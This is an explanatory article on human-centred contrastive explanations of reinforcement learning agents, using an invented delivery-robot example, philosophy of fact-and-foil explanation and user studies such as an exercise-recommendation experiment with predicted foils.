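# Human-centred contrastive explanations of reinforcement learning agents

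## Reinforcement learning agents and the question "why this rather than that?"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have built such agents for video games, robots and self-driving cars, and are developing them to help plan medical treatment. A trained agent often performs very well, but its training gives it no way to explain to a person why it did one thing rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to provide these explanations. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

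A contrastive explanation compares what the agent did with something else it could have done, usually what the person expected. In human-centred work, both the alternative and the wording must also suit the person who asks. The vocabulary comes partly from reinforcement learning and partly from the philosophy of explanation, and some terms have more than one meaning.

### How an agent decides

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will, which usually includes a robot's own motors.

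Designers use the reward to specify what they want the agent to achieve, and the agent learns how through training. A chess agent gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It gets nothing for capturing pieces, because an agent rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A robot that has to get out of a maze commonly gets −1 for every step before it exits, so its total reward is highest when it leaves fastest.

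That total is what the agent learns to maximise, and the next reward matters only as a part of it. In symbols, the agent is in state Sₜ at time t, takes action Aₜ, and receives reward Rₜ₊₁. The return is the sum of everything that follows:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight. Barto points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that tasks which always end don't need discounting, so γ can be 1 and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

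Two more terms complete the set. The policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state, so that π(s) = a. (Some policies give a probability for each action instead.) The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a], with π choosing every later action.

The E denotes an average over the possible random outcomes. Once the Q-values are accurate, the agent can act well without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

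Training has to find these numbers. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Each update moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best the agent can expect from the next state. Over many trips, a reward at the end of a route affects the estimates for earlier and earlier states, until it reaches the decision at the start. Large problems have too many states for a table of Q-values, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. Some algorithms also train a network that represents the policy directly.

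### An invented example: the delivery robot

In this invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels across a building and can choose among three routes. Each step earns a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The short corridor takes 4 steps, but on 20% of trips the robot slips and receives an additional penalty of 20. The long corridor takes 7 steps and has no additional penalty. The lobby also takes 7 steps, plus a wait with an average penalty of 0.5.

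| Route | Cost of the steps | Other expected cost | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 4 | 0.2 × 20 = 4, from slipping | −8 |
| Long corridor | 7 | none | −7 |
| Lobby | 7 | 0.5, from waiting | −7.5 |

The robot takes the long corridor because −7 is the highest of the three values. A worker who sees it set off asks why it did not take the short one.

The value of −8 is an average that no single trip produces. Four trips in five have a return of −4, and the fifth has a return of −24. On most days the short corridor would have been the better route.

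### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

Most work on explaining machine learning deals with classifiers, models that take one input and return one label, such as "accept" or "reject" for a loan application. Agents look similar on the surface. As Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) acknowledge in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent takes a state and returns an action, often using the same sort of neural network. Tools made for classifiers therefore work on agents too, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

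Agents differ from classifiers because a classifier treats each input separately, while an agent's current state results from its earlier actions, and it acts to reach future states. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. If a user asks why it moved right, the reason may lie in the past (it picked up the blue key some moves ago), in the future (the blue lock is in that direction), or in a trade-off between objectives, since the fastest path crosses ice that carries a small risk of a large penalty. The features of the current square do not show which of these reasons apply. Agents also have no natural equivalent of a classifier's training data set, which several explanation methods rely on.

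The delivery robot shows the same problem more clearly. The reason against taking the short corridor is a slip that might have happened some steps later, but never did because the robot went the other way. A saliency map of the robot's camera image when it made the choice could at best mark the entrance to the corridor.

Training also leaves an agent with a higher value for one action than for another but no record of why or how that difference arose, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. Delayed rewards make this worse because they spread backwards through the value estimates during learning, so a decisive action may have earned no positive reward of its own.

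An explanation in terms of an agent's states and rewards can be accurate but of little use to a person. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The agent works with coordinates and numerical rewards, and has no concept of a monster that is trying to stop it. Similarly, the worker in the corridor could get the true answer "because −7 is greater than −8", but the −8 combines the length of the walk with the danger of slipping, which the worker would want to hear about separately. One way to separate them is reward decomposition, which keeps a Q-value for each kind of reward.

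### Fact and foil

The worker's question contains a fact and a foil. The fact is what the agent did, which was to take the long corridor. The foil is the alternative the worker compares it with, the short corridor. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of how people explain things to one another, brought them to a wide audience in computer science. People often leave the foil out. Someone who asks "Why did it go that way?" could be asking why the agent didn't take the short corridor, why it didn't go through the lobby, or why it didn't wait for the next parcel.

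A contrastive explanation gives the differences that account for the fact rather than the foil. Miller's second paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), sets out two precise versions. For the philosopher David Lewis, one explains why P happened rather than Q by citing an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. Lewis gives the example that he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably have had no part in a visit to Oxford. Lipton's version refers only to what actually happened. One names something that caused P and points out that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the case where Q failed to happen.

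On either version, the explanation leaves out whatever the two cases share. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture "crow". The beak and feathers don't explain why it did not choose "magpie", because magpies have them too, so the answer has to be about colouring or wingspan. In the delivery case, the parcel, the destination and the penalty for each step are the same on every route. The difference is that the short corridor saves three steps and brings a risk of slipping.

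The foil in the worker's question is hypothetical, because the robot could not take both corridors on one trip. Miller distinguishes this from a question about two things that both happened, such as why the robot took the long corridor today but the short one yesterday, or why this robot takes the long corridor while another takes the short one. Miller calls the second event a surrogate. Answering such a question requires finding what differed between two real situations.

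A complete explanation does without a foil. For a single event, it lists all the causes. For a policy, it describes what the agent does in every state, and Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, write both kinds of policy explanation as functions that a person can read. The complete one simply returns the agent's action:

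e(s) = π(s)

The contrastive explanation uses a second policy, π′, that the person already knows. It returns π(s) in states where the two policies differ and "same as contrast" everywhere else. If the worker assumes that delivery robots always take the fewest steps, the explanation would list the long corridor as an exception, and the worker could rely on the familiar rule for the rest. This notion is weaker than Lipton's because it covers how the two policies' actions differ but not what causes the differences.

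### One decision or the whole policy

Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation, such as a saliency map for one move in a game, covers a single decision. A global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. Examples include a decision tree that imitates the entire policy and a reel of selected moments meant to convey what the agent can and cannot do. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, makes the same distinction between local and global as the older surveys.

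Between explanations of a single action and of the complete policy are explanations of a particular sequence of actions. Saulières puts these in a separate category and found only 13 works that offer them. For van der Waa and colleagues, the fact in a question can be one action, several actions in a row or the complete policy.

Whether an explanation is local or global is independent of whether it is contrastive or complete. The worker's question is contrastive and local, while "Why does the robot avoid the short corridor, when the old one always used it?" is contrastive and global, or close to it.

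### Contrastive, counterfactual, and contrastive learning

In the broad sense, a counterfactual is a situation or course of events that did not happen, such as the result of an action not taken. Authors disagree about how counterfactuals relate to contrastive explanation.

Miller's review distinguishes foils from counterfactuals. A foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual is a case in which a cause was different. For the delivery robot, the foil is the trip by the short corridor, and a counterfactual in this narrow sense would be a building where the robot slips on only 10% of trips. The short corridor would then be worth −6, and the robot would take it. Narayanan and colleagues adopt the same distinction. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) also stresses that the two terms are not synonyms, but acknowledges that many writers use them interchangeably.

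Other papers treat either contrastive or counterfactual explanations as a subclass of the other, but they differ on which is the broader class. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of methods for classifiers, treats counterfactuals as one kind of contrastive explanation. Another kind is the semi-factual, an "even if" statement in which the input changes and the output does not. (For example, even if the robot slipped on 16% of trips, it would still take the long corridor, since the short one would be worth −7.2.) *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) instead defines a contrastive explanation as a counterfactual explanation that meets an extra condition, which is that with everything else held fixed, the decision changes only if every feature that the explanation cites changes. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*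 (2026) instead uses "counterfactual" to mean the foil, the unspoken alternative in a why-question.

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) clears up much of this confusion by defining a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, choose the "if" and try to work out the "then". Researchers who explain classifiers start with the "then", such as an approved loan, and search for an "if" that would produce it.

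An agent's action can be either the "if" or the "then" of a counterfactual, because it is both an input to the environment and the output of the policy. The action is the "if" in "If the robot had taken the short corridor, the trip would have cost 4 or 24." It is the "then" in "If the robot slipped on fewer than 15% of trips, it would have taken the short corridor." Both counterfactuals are about the same foil, but they give the worker quite different information.

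Papers on reinforcement learning agents use "counterfactual" in different senses. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as a similar state in which the agent would act differently. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead searches for a different course of action that would have led to a better result. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions about agents in ordinary language, uses the word for its answers to "why not?" questions about one action, a style of behaviour or a different policy. Gajcin and Dusparic broaden the idea to fifteen kinds, combining five things that could have been different (the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events and social expectations) with three things that could change as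 a result (an action, a plan or a whole policy).

A contrastive explanation can use either sort of counterfactual, or neither. For example, "The short corridor is slippery and the long one is not" answers the worker's question without a counterfactual.

Contrastive learning is a technique for training neural networks and is different from contrastive explanation. The network is trained on pairs of examples and learns to give similar internal representations to those that belong together and dissimilar ones to those that do not. The similar names can be very misleading. For example, *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a "counterfactual contrastive objective", which pairs runs according to whether they had the same outcome. Runs that start from the same or a similar situation but end differently serve as the negative pairs. The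 objective is used to train a better model of the world for a robot's planner, and no person receives an explanation.

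## Why an explanation might need both a contrast and a particular listener

When the worker asks why the delivery robot did not take the short corridor, the answer could list everything that affected the choice, or only what differs between the two corridors. The argument for giving the differences, and for fitting them to the worker, has four premises:

1. People who ask why something happened usually have a foil in mind, whether or not they mention it.
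2. An answer that gives only what differs between the fact and the foil is shorter than a complete answer and more relevant.
3. The foil is usually what the person expected to happen.
4. People who share a foil can still lack different pieces of information.

If all four claims are true, an explanation needs both a contrast and a particular listener. A designer who chooses the foil without considering the listener may answer a question the listener didn't ask, and even with the right foil may tell them something they already know. In computer science, this argument comes mainly from Miller's review, which covers more than 250 social science publications on explanation.

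### Why the differences can be enough

Most events have many causes, and a cause that explains an event to one person may not explain it to another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant there might blame the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization might blame the government's failure to store enough food. Both are causes, but in Lipton's view the two people have different foils, meaning the alternatives they compare the famine with. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries.

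Lipton set out his own version of contrastive explanation, the difference condition, in a 1990 essay. It requires that the cause cited have no counterpart in the other case. Suppose that Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not have it too. Lipton thinks that Lewis's version is too lenient. Smith's syphilis could not have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes Lewis's test even if Jones had syphilis too. The invitation from Monash would also pass even if Oxford had invited Lewis as well.

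A true answer can still be useless if it doesn't address the alternative the listener expected. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of Mr Jones, who opened a window because he was hot. If the person asking expected him to turn on the air conditioning, the heat doesn't explain why he opened the window instead, because it was an equally good reason to do either.

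Finding one difference is usually easier than finding every cause. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) discusses an example from Lipton, who went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when he could have seen *Candide*. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he went out at all.

According to Miller, contrastive questions have two practical advantages for programs that explain their decisions. A program can answer without working out every cause, and a person who names a foil reveals which part of the program's reasoning they do not understand.

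The delivery robot fits the difference condition less well. Smith can be compared with Jones, but the robot made only one trip, so there is no second trip to search for a missing cause. Lipton lists this among the open problems of his account. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, although there is no second thermometer to compare it with. He also leaves open what to do when several differences work against each other, as they do in the building, where the short corridor saves three steps but adds an average slipping penalty of 4. A worker who hears only about the slipping learns the reason against the short corridor, but not that it outweighs the three steps saved.

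A shorter explanation is not always better. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) describe a man, Bob, who comes home to find his milk gone and asks a housemate why. Two other housemates both drank some, and either of them alone would account for the loss. Naming one would be shorter, but Bob needs both names because he wants to stop it happening again.

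### Where the foil comes from

Gijsbers retells the story of a priest who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

To avoid Sutton's mistake, an explainer has to work out which foil the other person has in mind. Miller's review reports that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, which suggests that the foil is what they expected instead. Other cues might also help identify it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, had participants read short stories and judge which foil the person asking a why-question had in mind. The participants also rated how much they had expected each foil, how similar it was to what happened, and how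 strongly they felt in hindsight that it could have happened. In the delivery building, these cues could suggest different foils. The worker expects the short corridor, but the lobby is arguably more similar to what the robot did, since it also takes seven steps.

A foil can also be something the person wants rather than expects. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, illustrate the difference with Belgian employment figures. In 2006, 61% of working-age Belgians had jobs. Someone who had expected the European Union's average of 64.4% would ask what they had overlooked. Someone who compares the figure with the Union's target of 70% wants to know what to change, so the answer has to include a cause people can influence.

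A building manager might know that a delivery robot avoids the short corridor, but want faster deliveries and ask why it doesn't go that way. The most useful answer for her is that the robot would take the short corridor if it slipped on fewer than 15% of trips. This answer is useful because she can buy a better floor covering.

Designers may be badly placed to guess any of this. Miller and colleagues warn that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. Their paper's title includes the phrase "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", a reference to a book in which Alan Cooper blamed poor software on programmers who design for themselves. As a rough check, they reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on the topic, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, only one presented an algorithm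 based on such research, and four included evaluations that used data on human behaviour.

This scan is nine years old, and the paper describes it as "merely illustrative", but the problem persists. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports a large-scale experiment in which developers struggled to design meaningful explanations for end users.

### Two workers with the same question

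Suppose the designer does find the right foil. Two workers expected the robot to take the short corridor and ask why it did not. Worker A thinks the robot slips on only 5% of trips. Worker B knows how often it slips, but thinks the penalty for a slip is 5 when it is 20.

| | Chance of a slip | Cost of a slip | Value of the short corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20% | 20 | −4 − 0.2 × 20 = −8 |
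| Worker A | 5% | 20 | −4 − 0.05 × 20 = −5 |
| Worker B | 20% | 5 | −4 − 0.2 × 5 = −5 |

Both workers value the long corridor at −7, so the robot's choice looks like a mistake to both, but they need different corrections. "It slips on one trip in five" would change A's mind, because A's value for the short corridor would fall to −8. B already knew this and would stay at −5. "The penalty for a slip is 20" would change B's mind but not A's. "Because the short corridor is slippery" describes a real difference between the corridors but would help neither worker, since both had already allowed for some slipping.

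Lipton holds that listeners need different answers because they have different foils, but that does not help here because A and B have the same foil. According to Harding and colleagues, the philosopher James Woodward holds that context only settles the foil, and that once the foil is fixed, the quality of an explanation no longer depends on the conversation. Harding and colleagues disagree, arguing that a good explanation has to be useful to a listener with particular knowledge and interests. In one of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob didn't know about the trip, but it may be a poor one if he did, or if he knows that it rained in Rome all week.

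Their model represents Bob's knowledge as a set of possible situations, each with a probability. In its simplest form, when Bob hears a message m, he rules out the situations in which m is false and rescales the rest:

P(situation | m) ∝ P(situation) × (1 if m is true in that situation, 0 if not)

Suppose that Alice gets a tan if she is in Rome and it is sunny there, or if she goes to a tanning salon. Five combinations of trip, sun and salon would leave her tanned. Being in Rome is a cause of the tan in only two of them, and it is sunny in both, so if Bob is told that Alice is tanned because she was in Rome, he also learns that it was sunny there.

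A fact the listener already knows can still explain something. Bob may know that a burnt house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not which of the two matters for fires. Hearing "because the roof was thatched" then gives him the missing connection between the roof and the fire.

Inferences like these could partly make up for a badly chosen answer. Suppose worker B trusts the robot's judgement and hears that it avoids the short corridor because it slips there on one trip in five. B can work out that a slip must cost more than 15, since otherwise the short corridor would be at least as good as the long one. A worker who doesn't trust the robot is more likely to conclude that it is wrong.

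A simpler solution is to give everyone both numbers. In this example that takes only a few more words, so tailoring the answer saves very little. Tailoring matters more when a decision depends on dozens of quantities and the explainer has to choose among them. One way to choose is model reconciliation, which corrects the receiver's model of the task until the agent's behaviour makes sense in it.

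### What people ask household robots

All of this assumes that people want to ask "why this rather than that?" Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, tested what people would ask. Each of their 100 online participants watched four or five of 15 videos and read two of 7 written reports about robots doing housework. The videos averaged about 35 seconds and showed tasks like cooking, tidying and folding clothes, while the reports described what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video or report, participants wrote four questions that the robot should be able to answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the robot could answer them. The instructions asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself and its behaviour.

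After removing disguised commands, jokes and unclear entries, the researchers had 1,893 questions. One researcher sorted these into 12 categories, and a second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79%.

Only 9.8% of the questions were why-questions. The largest category, at 21.4%, asked about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Questions about the robot's abilities (12.6%) and about how well the task had gone (10.7%) were also more common than why-questions. Of the why-questions, 28% named an alternative, as when a participant asked why the robot had picked an orange and not some other fruit, so explicit contrasts made up about 3% of all questions.

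Participants also rated why-questions second-lowest in importance of any category, with an estimated average of 3.58. Only questions about the robot's mental states scored lower, at 3.53. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, scored highest, at 4.01. Their lead over why-questions is statistically significant but less than half a point, and every category averaged above 3.5. Like contrastive questions, many of the top-rated questions ("what would you do if…?") require a prediction about events that have not happened.

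People's experience with robots affected what they asked. The 76 participants who reported little experience asked more about the details of what the robot did (23.3% of their questions, against 15.7% for the 24 more experienced participants) and about the state of the surroundings (9.8% against 3.1%). The experienced group asked more about potential problems and about how the robot made its decisions, by 4.6 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. That group is small, and only four participants in the study had ever programmed a robot.

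The format made a bigger difference. Of the questions participants wrote after reading a report, 36% were about details, compared with only 16% after watching a video, where they could see many of the details. Overall, the study supports fitting explanations to the receiver more strongly than making them contrastive.

Defenders of contrastive explanation can reply that a foil does not have to be explicit. Wachowiak and colleagues themselves point out that a robot asked why it chose the orange could work out the foil from the other fruit on the table. The participants did not say what they had in mind, so it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining 72% of why-questions had a foil.

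The study may also understate how often people ask why. If surprise prompts these questions, participants watching short, mostly successful demonstrations by unfamiliar robots should ask few of them. Miller cites earlier user studies by Lim and Dey in which people often asked "Why not…?" about applications that adapt to their user's situation. But the reply about implicit foils covers only why-questions, and an agent that could answer only those could not have answered most of the questions participants asked in the robot study.

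### Whether every why-question has a foil

According to Miller, most authors in the area think that all why-questions have a foil, even if it is implicit. Several philosophers disagree. In their best-known counterexample, which comes from Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick, someone wants to know why a sample of copper burns green, without wondering why it did not burn red or yellow. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews the debate about this example.

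Gijsbers extends the example to address the obvious response that the foil is any other colour. Someone asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every foil suggested, including a flame of another colour and some other green object. The only foil left is that there is no green flame here. But "either there is a green flame here or there is not" is always true, so adding this foil does not narrow the question. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben calls this kind of addition "a tedious pleonasm". Such a foil also removes the practical advantage of a contrast, since Lipton argued that explaining why P happened rather than not-P means giving all the causes of P.

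Different questions need different sorts of answer. Miller reports earlier work by Van Bouwel and Weber, who suggest that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. Weber and Van Bouwel add questions about what two cases have in common, such as why both John and Peter stole something. If a worker asks why two different robots both avoid the short corridor, a list of differences between the robots won't help, because the worker wants to know the shared cause.

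*Why understanding-why is contrastive* (2021) defends the opposite view. Whether we can correctly say that someone understands why something happened seems to depend on the alternatives under consideration. For example, a worker can understand why the robot took the long corridor rather than the short one, but not why it didn't go through the lobby.

Gijsbers thinks the two sides can agree. On his account, a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full one, which would cover every possible foil. Nobody gives the full explanation of an event, because it would have to include the event's entire causal history. Shan doubts that the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation is still useful if all actual explanations are partial in this way.

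The distinction is still useful for trained agents, because a complete explanation of a policy, unlike that of an event, can be quite short. The delivery robot's choice fits into a three-row table, where a worker can look up the answer for the short corridor and for the lobby. Since a complete answer is possible here, the argument for contrasts has to be that they are easier to use. Miller anticipates this objection and replies that people seem to be "cognitively wired" for contrastive explanations, however short the alternative. His evidence comes from how people explain things to each other, and Narayanan and colleagues tested with users whether it carries over to agents' policies.

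## Choosing the alternative to compare with

When a worker asks only "Why did it go that way?", the explainer has to choose the foil, and the reason the worker hears depends on that choice. For example, the explanation for taking the long corridor would be the risk of slipping if the foil is the short corridor, or the wait if the foil is the lobby.

An explainer can compare the agent's behaviour with the agent's second-best action, an alternative the person states, a policy the person already knows, or a prediction of what the person would have chosen. The alternative, called the foil, is model-centred if it comes from the agent's ranking of its options and human-centred if it comes from what a person thinks.

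### The agent's second-best action

The easiest foil to obtain is the action with the second-highest Q-value, because an agent that learns Q-values has already computed it and the explainer needs no information about the person. COViz, a method that shows where two actions lead, uses this foil by default. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) assume that the agent's second choice is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. They leave user-chosen foils to future work.

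The person may never have considered the agent's second choice. In the delivery building, the lobby comes second at −7.5 and the short corridor comes last at −8, so the default answer is that the robot avoided the lobby because of the wait. This is true, but the worker expected the robot to take the short corridor, and the answer doesn't mention the slipping.

The default works well when the person and the agent rank the options similarly, but people mostly want explanations when the two rankings differ. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described a kitchen robot's unexpected actions to 33 people. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

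Tasks made up of many small steps pose a further problem. A Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first action, so the "alternative" may be one odd step followed by a return to the original route, which few people would have expected.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) explains why the chess program Stockfish prefers one move to another. Its first example uses a human-centred foil, comparing Stockfish's choice with the move Viswanathan Anand played in a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen. For its test set of 100 positions, the paper switches to model-centred foils, which are alternatives that Stockfish rated within half a pawn of its own second-best move. The method can compare any two moves, but the test scores don't measure how well it explains the mistakes people actually make.

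They also required the alternative to be at least three-quarters of a pawn worse than the best move. Without a margin like this, a second-best alternative can be so close in value to the chosen action that there is little to explain.

### An alternative the person states

The obvious way to find out what a user expected is to ask. Some systems, such as that of van der Waa and colleagues, then build a complete foil policy from the answer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a system that instead generates the situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected.

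Asking takes some of the person's time, and the system has to understand the reply. A loose description of behaviour is harder to process than an action chosen from a fixed list. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to turn such descriptions into numerical adjustments to the agent's actions. If the user wants to compare the agent with an entirely different controller, such as one that only switches between two settings, the language model writes code for it. If the language model makes a mistake at this stage, the explanation compares the agent with an alternative the user didn't ask about.

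This approach also assumes that the person has an alternative in mind and will state it. Most why-questions in the study of household robots did not name one. A system can ask for the alternative, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) recommends making sure that the foil matches the user's expectation. But someone who hasn't noticed anything odd will not ask for an explanation.

### A policy the person already knows

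People who remember how an agent behaved before it was replaced or updated already have a foil. For example, a worker may remember that the old robot always used the short corridor.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies people who give an agent feedback and then judge whether its new policy is better. An online experiment compared four ways of choosing which demonstrations of the old and new policies to show side by side. Demonstrations selected for a salient contrast helped participants judge the change more accurately. They also counteracted a mistaken default assumption that feedback always helps, which watching the new policy alone might not correct.

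Using a familiar policy as the foil requires the designer to keep the old policy runnable and the person to remember it correctly. Someone who has no familiar policy must first learn one, as participants did in the study by Narayanan and colleagues. For a worker who started last week, the old robot has no advantage as a foil. Even someone who knows the old policy well may need a different foil if they already accept that the new robot behaves differently and are puzzled by something else.

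### Predicting the foil: the exercise experiment

The remaining option is to predict the person's alternative without asking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this idea. Participants chose exercises for fictional people with help from an AI.

One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for her. The AI suggested pilates, and the explanation compared pilates with resistance training, described as the choice many people would make.

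Four modules produced this explanation.

**The task model** chooses the fact. It gives each exercise y a score for each person x:

score(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g is a list of numbers measuring how well the exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is a list of weights for how much each of these matters. The researchers learned one set of weights, w_expert, from 322 pairwise comparisons of exercises made by an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The model matched the expert's choices in 86% of comparisons for people who were not in its training data.

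**The human model** chooses the foil. It has the same form, but its weights, w_human, come from 100 choices made by 20 people without AI help. It predicted 69% of held-out comparisons correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two rules side by side are:

- fact = the exercise with the highest w_expert · g(x, y)
- foil = the exercise other than the fact with the highest w_human · g(x, y)

Replacing w_human with w_expert in the second rule would give the model-centred foil, which is the task model's own second choice. Buçinca and colleagues generated ten sets of 100 fictional people to see how much this matters. The two kinds of foil matched in only 62.7% of cases.

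**The contrast module** finds the differences. For each item c in the list, it calculates

Δ_c = w_expert,c × [g_c(x, fact) − g_c(x, foil)]

A positive result is a reason for the fact, and a negative one is a reason for the foil. For example, Pilates does better than resistance training on flexibility but worse on muscle building. The calculation uses only the expert's weights, so the module identifies where the exercises differ but not which of the person's beliefs is wrong. Two people who favour resistance training for different reasons would get the same explanation.

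**The presentation module**, the language model GPT-4, turned the results into a short text. It also added everyday facts that link an exercise to a goal, for example that cardio helps with weight loss.

In the experiment, the researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It used the expert's weights on 10 of 14 tasks and suggested a wrong answer people were likely to give on the other four. Participants first chose exercises for five people without help, then completed the 14 tasks in one of five conditions, and finally chose for five more people without help. The researchers recruited 800 US adults online and kept 628 after removing those who rushed, took very long breaks or seemed to misunderstand the task. They measured learning by the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five.

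| Condition | What participants received | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 32% |
| One-sided | The suggestion and all the reasons for it | 39% |
| Random foil | A comparison with one of the other six exercises, chosen at random | 41% |
| Own choice as foil | A comparison with the exercise they had just chosen | 43% |
| Predicted foil | A comparison with the human model's choice | 47% |

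Participants scored 0.35 standard deviations higher with explanations that used predicted foils than with one-sided explanations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60, p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons), a difference of 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. Compared with having no AI, explanations with predicted foils improved scores by 0.65 standard deviations, while one-sided explanations did not improve them significantly.

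The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. Predicted foils outperformed random ones by 0.26 standard deviations, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because every exercise on the list met at least some of a person's needs, so even a random foil was worth considering. In medicine, by contrast, a random treatment would often be obviously useless or harmful.

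The study had no condition that used the task model's second choice as the foil. That comparison matters most for reinforcement learning, where the second-best action is the usual default. Since the two foils are the same almost two-thirds of the time in this task, any difference in learning would probably be small and hard to detect.

Accuracy during the 14 tasks with AI support hardly varied. Participants scored 56% with predicted foils, 57% with their own choice as the foil and 58% with one-sided explanations. Neither difference from the one-sided condition was significant (−0.15 and −0.08 standard deviations). When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with both predicted foils and one-sided explanations. This is partly because the study was designed so that the predicted foil was wrong whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong.

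Naming a foil also makes people more likely to choose it. Among participants who rejected the AI's suggestion, those shown a foil chose that exercise more often than those in the one-sided condition did. The effect was about as large for random foils as for predicted ones.

Using a person's own choice as the foil produced no more learning than using a predicted one, though their own choice should in principle be the perfect foil. The estimated difference was 0.18 standard deviations in favour of the prediction, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.43, so the two may be equally good or the prediction may be moderately better. Participants who had to choose first also felt less competent, less free in their decisions and less connected to the AI. These feelings are a poor guide to what people learned, since perceived competence did not correlate with actual learning, but they could affect whether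 people keep using the system.

The benefit of predicted foils also depended on the participant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking reached 52% on the final test, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

### From exercises to agents

The rule for choosing a foil also applies to reinforcement learning if Q-values replace the scores. Worker A from the earlier example, who thinks the robot slips on only 5% of trips, would value the three routes as follows.

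| | Short corridor | Long corridor | Lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's Q-value | −8 | −7 | −7.5 |
| Worker A's value | −5 | −7 | −7.5 |

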